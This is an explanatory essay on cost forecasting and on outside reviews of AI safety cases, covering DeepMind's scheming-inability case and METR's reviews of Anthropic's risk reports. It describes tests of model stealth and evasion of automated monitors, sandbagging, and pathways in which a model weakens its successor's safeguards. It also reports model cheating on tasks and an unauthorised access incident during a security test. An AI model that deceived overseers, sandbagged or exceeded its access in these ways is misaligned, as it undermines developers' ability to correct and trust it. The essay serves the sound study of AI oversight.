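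The 6% matches the lower limit in Mott MacDonald's study, which was a target for projects with effective risk management. The 2006 guidance made this target the normal assumption. So tie ignored the best available data, but it could have followed the latest official rules and still set a budget that was much too small. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that the risks in such projects were very rarely in single digits, even at that late stage.

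He had proposed a simpler rule in 2004 for projects already under way. The uplift shrinks in proportion to the budget spent, so a project that has spent 30% of its budget keeps 70% of the original uplift. The rule is arbitrary, but a project manager cannot shrink the uplift just by expressing confidence.

When Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported in 2018, the department's rail uplifts were still based on the old data. Their newer and larger set of rail projects had a lower P40 overrun and a higher P80, so moderate overruns had become less common and large ones had become worse. The inquiry recommended reviewing the guidance at least every five years. Oxford Global Projects, a firm both men work with, has since updated the evidence for the department.

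*Peer review of optimism bias research report*, a review of that research by outside experts, recommended comparing types of project by their mean overruns instead of their medians, because economic appraisals need the mean. The mean can be much higher than the median when a few projects go badly wrong. In a class of 89 tramway extensions that the firm compiled for Edinburgh, the median overrun was 17% but the mean was 32%. A government that built ten such extensions, each with a base cost of £100 million, and funded them all at P50 would set aside £1.17 billion but should expect to spend £1.32 billion. With overruns distributed like this, savings on some projects would usually be too small to pay for overruns on others. The 2004 guidance had relied on such savings when it suggested that P50 was suitable for a funder with many projects.

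### Which projects count as similar

A narrow class matches the new project more closely than a broad one but may contain too few cases to show how bad the worst results can be. Under the 2004 guidance, a class should have at least ten projects, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier later suggested 20 to 30. A proposer who gets to choose the class can pick one that gives a convenient forecast, as tie did with its three roads.

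One safeguard is to test statistically which differences between projects matter. When Edinburgh council planned the tram extension to Newhaven, it commissioned Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the for York Place to Newhaven Project*. The forecasters started with 152 light rail projects worldwide. They found no significant difference in cost overruns by region, length of line or date of approval, but extensions had overrun less than new systems, so they kept only the 89 extensions and upgrades. The finding about dates partly answers the complaint that reference classes rely on old data. The finding about extensions was only just significant (p = 0.05), and acting on it favoured the client by lowering the uplift.

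The council had a base estimate of £164.1 million and a contingency of £43.2 million, or 26%. In the reference class, 61% of projects had stayed within that margin. A P80 budget, which has an 80% chance of being sufficient, would have been £257.6 million. The forecasters told the council that its budget was "more likely to be sufficient than not". They said the extension might be less risky than the other projects because the design was advanced and builders had already moved some of the underground pipes, but they could not quantify these advantages. They also noted that HS2, the high-speed railway from London, had recently received funding at a similar level of risk; the government cancelled its northern leg in 2023 after HS2's costs had risen sharply.

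The £207.3 million that The Herald reported for the extension is exactly the base estimate plus the contingency. Either the project spent all of the contingency or the newspaper was quoting the budget. Either way, one project staying within a P61 budget is weak evidence for the forecast, since most projects with such a budget should stay within it.

Some proposers object that no class can represent their project because nothing like it has been done before. The tram company made a version of this argument. It believed it could remove the risks that had affected earlier tramways by finishing the design before agreeing a price and moving the underground pipes before laying track. It did not finish either task in time. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that he would accept an adjustment for a team with a documented record of beating the average, but that he had never seen a case in which an adjustment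 proved justified. He and Budzier advise treating a first-time innovation as an extra risk.

A reference-class forecast is a good answer to a tram promoter, because dozens of other cities have built trams. It doesn't help much where there are few comparable projects, or where the outcome of interest has hardly ever occurred, as with catastrophic harm from AI.

### The dispute over causes, and tests of accuracy

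Peter Love, a construction researcher in Australia, rejects Flyvbjerg's explanation of why projects overrun. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that costs grow mainly because clients change what they want, designs develop and builders run into problems on site, and that Flyvbjerg had not shown planners to be deluded or dishonest. They also objected to measuring overruns from an early budget, because the project may have changed a good deal before anyone signs a building contract. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied the same year in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*. They accepted that changes of scope and bad ground push up costs, but regarded these as immediate causes. They argued that planners know such things happen but, because of bias, still allow too little for them.

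Edinburgh gives some support to both. The immediate causes were the kind Love describes. The design was late, and moving the pipes and cables cost about £50 million more than planned. But Arup had warned in 2004 that the cost of this work could vary substantially, and tie had allowed only £8.5 million for the risk when it signed the main contract in May 2008. By then its managers knew the design and the pipe and cable work were both behind schedule, yet they had not rerun the risk analysis since 1 March.

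A reference-class forecast doesn't depend on who is right, because past overruns include the effects of bad luck, changes of mind and bias. Love's point about the starting date is more relevant, because an uplift is valid only for estimates made at the same stage as those in the reference class. The department's 2006 guidance shows what happens when officials ignore this.

Reference-class forecasting has had fewer direct tests of accuracy than one would expect for a method in official use. In the best-known test, published in 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke of Ghent University used data from real projects to compare it with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final cost from spending and progress so far. The reference-class forecasts were the most accurate for both cost and time. This independent evidence is useful because Flyvbjerg devised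 much of the practical method, supplied the data for the British uplifts, advised the inquiry and supervised the forecast for the extension. But the projects tested were fairly ordinary, and the method may be less accurate for rare and very expensive ones, which have fewer good comparisons.

For the same decision on the Edinburgh tram in 2007, tie's simulation gave a P90 allowance of 15% and the rail data gave 68%. The actual overrun was 52%. One case can't establish that reference-class forecasting is accurate, but an overrun so far above the simulation's P90 should be very rare if the simulation's probabilities were sound.

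### When proposers expect the uplift

An uplift corrects an estimate only if that estimate is about as biased as the ones in the reference class. Once proposers know a reviewer will add 57%, they can lower their estimates to offset it. Suppose a promoter expects a line to cost £300 million but believes funders will reject anything above that. It can submit a base estimate of £191 million, and the uplift will bring the total back to £300 million. The reviewer will have followed the procedure correctly without removing any bias. A reviewer can guard against this by checking the base estimate separately, for example against the cost per kilometre of finished lines.

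A larger budget can also encourage spending. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that "if the money is there, it's going to be spent", and he warned in his 2004 guidance that uplifts could weaken cost control. He suggested a reserve that is hard to draw on, like Norway's, and contracts under which the builder shares in both savings and overruns. He also proposed that promoters pay part of any overrun. This was especially relevant to local transport in England, where central government then paid the full cost of most large schemes, so a council could win a tram line with a low estimate and leave someone else to cover the difference.

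## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A reviewer can add 57% to the estimated cost of a railway, but has no such correction for the claim that an AI model is unable to cause a disaster, and so has to examine the argument itself. In April 2026 a team led by Stephen Barrett, of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, did this for Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, and they concluded that the case did not yet justify its main claim.

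### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It is very hard to show that a model has no such aims, so they argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had them.

The first of the argument's two steps is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need basic situational awareness, meaning that it can work out and use facts about its own deployment, and it would need to be as good at stealth, the ability to get around oversight, as the most skilled humans. DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar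 oversight would have to be equally skilled.

The second step is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two abilities. DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking the company's rules, provided an overseer doesn't catch it. In one awareness test, a settings file limits the model to very short outputs, and the model can finish its task only by noticing the limit and changing the file.

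The model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It failed all 50 attempts on eight of the awareness tests. It did better on the stealth tests, succeeding about 45% and 35% of the time on two of them, similar to human performance.

If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe. The argument's apparent spare layer of protection depends entirely on the premise that harm requires both. Suppose, as an illustration, that there is an 80% chance that this premise is true and an independent 99% chance that the model lacks at least one of the abilities. The argument then holds with a probability of about 79%, and perfect tests would raise this to only 80%.

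### What the case covered

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, and followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was unsafe. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid simply adopting the others' opinions. They then tried to establish what DeepMind was claiming, and found this difficult.

DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, this covers harm from blunders as well as from scheming, but nearly all of the supporting argument is about scheming. The paper did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold, based on a New York AI law and a British government risk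 scale: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail, so a model used throughout the company could do far more damage than one used only within DeepMind.

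DeepMind had also not described the complete system in which the model would work. The reviewers wrote their own description, which listed eleven components, including the staff who set tasks and check results, the software that assembles prompts, and the system's memory, tools, access controls and monitors. In their view, DeepMind had tested only one component, the language model. The others could supply abilities the model lacked. For example, a prompt might reveal where the model is running, and a series of individually harmless actions might add up to something no monitor would notice. The reviewers slightly overstated their claim that only the model had been tested, since by their own account the awareness tests ran it as an agent on a Linux computer with access to files.

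They next made their own list of ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm, to compare with DeepMind's. Some of these risk pathways begin with a model that weakens the safeguards meant to contain its successor. It might add a line of code that makes a security scanner skip certain files. Others begin with human error. A researcher might mistakenly give a model powerful credentials and unrestricted internet access during a test, or an engineer might approve a coding assistant's change to server settings that later brings down Google's cloud services.

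The pathways that begin with human error matter most for DeepMind's argument because they require neither stealth nor situational awareness. The harm could therefore happen even if all of DeepMind's test results were correct. The reviewers rated these scenarios as moderately plausible, but they came up with them by brainstorming and had no data on how often such mistakes occur at Google.

Finally, the reviewers rated the system as highly critical, using three factors from car safety: how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems it could reach, and how easily someone could stop it. A car or aircraft system with a similar rating would need formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment, and DeepMind had published none of these.

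### Known doubts and the stealth premise

Two members of the team each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters, and then criticised the other's list. The published list contains 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted 10 of them. It had acknowledged, for example, that an AI can act faster than its overseers, that a company may save money by overseeing AI less closely than it oversees staff, and that its human comparison scores came from very few people.

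DeepMind deserves credit for publishing these doubts, but it did not resolve them. It said the case should hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes writing down a reason for raising each defeater and another for dismissing it. Under this system, DeepMind would have had to explain, for instance, why AI's speed did not undermine the comparison between AI and employees.

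Several of the reviewers' own defeaters concerned the first step of the argument. A model would not need much situational awareness if its prompt contained the relevant facts, and it would not need stealth if it could openly persuade staff to relax their oversight. DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with employees. DeepMind's sources on situational awareness supported the idea that it matters for scheming but did not establish how much a model would need.

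The reviewers also offered two counterexamples to the stealth premise. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither disaster required skill at deception. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change that the ordinary controls did not stop.

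Both were accidents, however, so whether they refute DeepMind depends on which of its claims is being tested. They are fair counterexamples to the headline claim, since a misaligned model could also make a disastrous mistake. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded that claim broadly, because it believed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

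The two accidents are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about deliberate sabotage. They show that a harmful change can pass through ordinary controls, and a saboteur could submit the same change and later call it a mistake. But very few of the many software changes companies make cause a disaster, so the accidents do not show that a saboteur could identify such a change in advance and get it approved. Knight's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

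The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after one of its traders hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. He deliberately deceived his employer under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above the threshold. DeepMind could reply that anyone who managed this must have been unusually skilled, which would fit its premise. It would then need to define "top human-level stealth" precisely enough to determine whether a trader at a large bank had it.

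### How much the tests showed

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that DeepMind tested for | Moderate |
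| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The safety case needs the second or the fourth claim, and both have weak support. Only two of the five stealth tests were very informative. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to slip forbidden content past an automated monitor. A model could fail the customer support test just by planning badly. The awareness tests varied even less. Nine of the eleven depended on whether the model noticed that it had to edit a settings file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

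A model might also fail the awareness tests because it gives up easily or uses tools clumsily. Every developer is trying to fix these weaknesses, so one model's failure is poor evidence that its successor will also fail.

The reviewers did not attach numbers to their ratings, because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been too subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence said that doing so made them examine it more closely, but that the results were not directly useful. Another team might well draw the line between "moderate" and "weak" elsewhere. The observation that nine tests measure much the same thing is more reliable, because anyone can check it against the test descriptions.

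### The three counter-cases

The reviewers then combined their strongest objections into three counter-cases. None of these tries to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause harm.

The review's first criticism is that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests. It gives six arguments for this, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. The most troubling concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model capable of scheming would have a motive to hide that ability, and DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but gave no reason to rule it out. Another is that the tests show only what a model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that fails to understand its situation from one that understands it and chooses not to act.

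The reviewers' third argument is that no known method of testing a system from the outside can demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion, which engineers aim for in systems that could cause severe harm. The arithmetic supports this, because if a model has no successes in n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty failed attempts are therefore compatible with a success rate of nearly 6%, and showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion attempts without a success.

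Google had dealt with part of this objection for a newer model five months before the review appeared. For Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff used automated checks and read transcripts to look for sandbagging. They found several places where the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but no sandbagging. In one stealth test, the model wrote that it might sandbag and then decided against it. These checks are useful, but they depend largely on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, which a model skilled at scheming might not do.

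The second counter-case is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without showing that it works. DeepMind assumed that people would supervise AI at least as effectively as they supervise employees, but didn't say who would approve the model's work or how quickly anyone could stop the model. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of a model can share the same fault. Reviewers also grow tired and learn to trust a system that is usually right. In DeepMind's own tests, models also swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

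This counter-case weakens the safety case most, because it challenges the step on which the rest of the argument depends and partly uses DeepMind's own evidence. But it is one-sided, because it lists only the ways in which AI is harder to supervise than people. A company can record everything a model does and test it thousands of times before giving it any work, which no employer can do with a new recruit.

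The third counter-case is that DeepMind examined the product but ignored the organisation around it. Test results are of limited use unless the company controls later changes to the model, protects its testing software from tampering, gives someone the power to resist commercial pressure, and employs competent people who can report problems without fear of blame.

Google's documents illustrate the problem of later changes. The company tested the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for stealth and situational awareness. It did not repeat those tests on the May version because it inferred from the March results that the new version was unlikely to be dangerous. It also ran the tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and applied the results to the final version, because other checks had found no material difference in ability between the two. Reusing results is a reasonable way to save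 time when the changes really are small, but the developer decides what counts as small, as Boeing did when it made MCAS more powerful.

### Whether the case supported a release

The reviewers applied the standards they thought appropriate for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make one. If the case was only research, some of their criticism does not apply, because a research paper does not need a hazard log or a numerical risk target.

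The evidence from 2025 is mixed. In the model card, Google cited the paper, reported the stealth and awareness results, and concluded that the model had not reached the level of concern. An internal council made the release decisions after reviewing safety data. But Google had released the experimental version in March, before DeepMind published its argument. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google described its thresholds for misalignment as "intended for illustration only" and attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

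Two months later the argument did influence a judgement about a release. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users, but they considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven awareness tests. Google still called this approach exploratory, but used it to discount the testers' unfavourable finding. The reviewers do not cite this episode, although it is the best justification for holding the argument to the standards of a deployment decision.

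Google revised its framework on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. The new *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) filled one of the gaps in the earlier approach by introducing a formal process for accepting the risk from models with enough stealth and situational awareness to threaten human control. But it also placed this level of ability in a new, lower category, for harm that is "significant but not severe", even though the definition is almost word for word that of the 2025 "critical" level. A model at this level now needs periodic risk assessments. Google requires a safety case only at the higher, critical levels, which for this type of risk depend on how far AI can speed up or automate AI research.

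DeepMind had an opportunity to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply, so it is unclear which criticisms it accepts and whether the draft influenced the new framework.

### Four person-months

The review took few resources, and a better-prepared team could have done it faster. Some members had never worked on a safety case and needed training, and the team spent much of its effort reconstructing information that DeepMind could have supplied. Many of the findings were already in the notes from the first reading. If the team had been in closer contact with DeepMind, as the evaluator METR was with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports, it could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents.

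The time a review takes is a bigger problem than its cost. The reviewers note that DeepMind meant its case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. A three-month review that started on the day of publication would have left one month to use the result. The review actually appeared almost a year after the paper, when Gemini 3 Pro was five months old. It also included only one round of criticism, and a developer's answers would normally lead to another.

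The reviewers' choice of method affected what they found. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had helped to invent Assurance 2.0, and some of the criticisms concern the format of the argument more than the safety of the model. For example, the reviewers objected that DeepMind had argued that the model lacked one ability or the other, a form of argument that their guidance discourages. Their objection to testing from the outside is a good reason to demand other kinds of evidence, but it doesn't help distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, because it applies to every current AI model. Their finding that eleven tests amounted to about three is more useful for that purpose, because DeepMind could respond by writing better tests.

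Barrett and Bloomfield returned to the case in August 2026, from a customer's point of view. With four other researchers, they imagined a robotics company that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 and rely on DeepMind's safety case as part of its own. The researchers found defeaters that the company could not overcome, so they limited the proposal to a coding agent for the product development team and added further controls. Even then, they lacked evidence that the controls would work. They finally replaced the decision to deploy with a smaller decision about whether to pay for better controls and gather the evidence that a later decision would need.

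## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports, Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risks from its own models. Anthropic has given METR far more help than DeepMind gave the team that reviewed its safety case. That team had to reconstruct much of what DeepMind could have told it. METR agreed every time that the risk was low, but it often found the reasoning weak. In November 2026 it also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

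| Review | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal evidence and one staff interview, over ten weeks | Check for confidential information |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions, over three weeks | Redaction and veto |
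| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February 2026 report | Unpublished supplement and survey questions, over seven weeks | Redaction and veto |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | The internal version of the report | Redaction and veto |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 report | Private report, internal data and about 15 interviews, over eleven weeks | Redaction of any non-public information |

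The first three reviews dealt with models that Anthropic had already released. Unlike gateway reviews, they came too late to inform the decision.

### The pilot report

According to the announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice, in case its safety policy later required such reports. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding a back door in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. It judged the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible, for three general reasons: the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

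METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an outside reviewer's questions can uncover an error in a developer's report. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions it wanted to rely on, for the company to confirm or deny. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Overseers read this for signs of bad intent, which is a poor safeguard if training has taught the model to leave such signs out. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the original report could not have found this error, because only Anthropic had the relevant facts.

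The mistake looks honest, since Anthropic investigated and reported a result that weakened its own case. METR had less protection against deliberate deception, and a company determined to mislead it could probably have done so. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training between models.

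METR mainly objected that Anthropic's second reason applied only to complex tasks. Recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a goal, might be simple enough for a model to do without writing anything down. Anthropic relied heavily on tests of the models' behaviour, and a model that recognised them could pass and then act differently elsewhere. METR still thought this unlikely for models as limited as Opus 4.

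An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant problems and nine minor ones, after Anthropic revised the report to address many of METR's points. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and did not change it.

Anthropic had also asked METR to judge the redactions in the risk report itself. METR found them small and justified, but it wanted readers to know more about a passage comparing the abilities of different models. Anthropic kept the figures secret but added a description of what it had shown METR. Readers of the final report therefore know what kind of evidence is missing and that METR has seen it.

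### Claude Opus 4.6

The second review was much quicker. METR received a draft report on 11 February 2026 and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR published both versions of its review and recommends the one that covers the original draft. This is good practice where optimism is a concern, because it shows what the developer wrote before an outsider challenged it.

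METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. But METR was unsure about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. The test scenarios were artificial, and METR expected the model to be able to recognise them. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in minor ways that Anthropic's assessment did not catch, so the assessment might have missed worse behaviour too. METR found 19 attempts in which the model cheated on its tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

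Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

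METR reviewed five redactions in the risk report and accepted all of them in substance, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review entirely, but not quietly, because it had allowed METR to tell people that the review was under way. In the end, METR only reworded one minor point, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

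METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined much more closely in its next review.

### A sound conclusion and a sound argument

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report considered the risk that a model able to do scientific research by itself might advance AI or weapons faster than anyone could prepare for. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic instead asked its staff whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of the 16 thought so.

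METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and the question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted only the five people who had initially given a more worrying answer to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, because its own trials with software developers had suggested that they can't.

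One of the five never withdrew their answer, but Anthropic counted it as a no because it thought the person had clearly been answering a different question. In March, METR had understood that all five had changed their minds. It found the miscount only when it reviewed the survey again and asked Anthropic about the follow-up.

The survey could not have supported Anthropic's conclusion even if the responses had been counted perfectly. All 16 employees would have chosen the lowest option if they all thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher, but they would also have done so if they all thought the chance was 40%. The result is equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it is no reason to favour 1% over 40%.

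The second gap METR found was that the survey could miss the danger. A model that could not replace researchers might still accelerate progress dramatically if it wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that the danger would appear in AI research before it appeared in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

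METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it explains that more evidence had arrived since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in the main fields, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so.

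A conclusion can be sound, in that everything we know supports it, even when the argument's own evidence and reasoning are not enough to support it. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, but the survey was weak evidence for it, because it would probably have produced much the same answer for a somewhat more dangerous model. This weakness matters because Anthropic would be making the same kind of judgement about each successor. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and stated that this agreement did not extend to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

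When Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6, it did not yet have evidence from months of uneventful use, because that evidence could come only after the release. Such evidence can justify keeping a model on the market, but not the original decision to release it.

Uneventful use is also better evidence for some claims than for others. If Opus 4.6 could have replaced researchers, customers would have noticed and had good reason to say so. Hidden bad intentions would be harder to notice. In its March review of sabotage risk, METR said it would have been less confident without the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a security test in January. Anthropic found the case in August and described it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity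 incidents* (2026).

The incident does not contradict METR's statement, because it happened in a test and not in public use. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Still, the incident shows that "no known incidents" depends on how hard someone has looked. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three other cases, but it missed the records of this one until it was collecting transcripts to share with METR for its review. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. METR had urged the company in October 2025 to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents.

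METR also published two versions of the May review. The first covered Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. The second assumed that Anthropic would stop counting the missing answer as a no and would describe the improvements to the model's tools as "modest". These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not make the survey better at detecting a dangerous model.

### The August report and its internal reviewers

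Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. METR had been asking for more caution of this kind since the pilot, though other events may have prompted the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, which had been METR's main concern in March.

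Anthropic's own staff had always done some of the checking. The Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a critique of the pilot report, which Anthropic published alongside METR's review, and METR read a draft of the team's critique of the Opus 4.6 report. An internal team can see more than most outsiders and can object before a report is finished. But its members work for Anthropic, so they have some of the same reasons to be cautious about using their access as Boeing's authorised representatives had. Publishing the team's critique helps because outside reviewers can then judge whether it was too gentle.

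For the August report, Anthropic also tried using a copy of Claude Mythos 5 as a reviewer. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with a conflict-of-interest disclosure, since a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. This may be a quick way to find inconsistencies across more documents than a person could read. It is poor evidence on misalignment, because the reviewer would be unreliable if Claude models were misaligned.

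Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, found the report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it" (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Ordinary readers can only presume this, but METR could compare the public text with a private one.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the first of METR's two reviews, was "relatively lightweight" and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized the result as METR questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low, much as it had in May.

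### New terms for evaluators

By the time this review appeared, Anthropic had announced better terms for later ones. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. They are embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer under agreed terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that METR may publish its conclusions about risk without an Anthropic veto, but the company can still require it to remove certain kinds of sensitive information.

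Anthropic's loss of the veto matters even though the company was not known to have used it on METR. A reviewer who knows the company can suppress a whole report has a reason to soften the worst findings to get the rest published. METR had said since March that it wanted Anthropic's control limited to redactions.

According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers had already spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher found weaknesses, although METR judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit. Reading a risk report would hardly have settled how well the software worked, so someone had to test it.

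Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong. It also says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is difficult when the evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and need its permission to see its systems.

The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR needs other reviewers to cover areas outside its expertise. It did not review the February report's sections on biological and chemical weapons because it says it lacks the relevant knowledge. In August Anthropic disclosed that its safeguards in this area had contained an unnoticed gap for 11 months, and it revised its earlier assessment for the worse. METR's agreement about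 automated research did not cover that part of the report, though a casual reader might have taken it as approval of the whole. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

### The warning threshold

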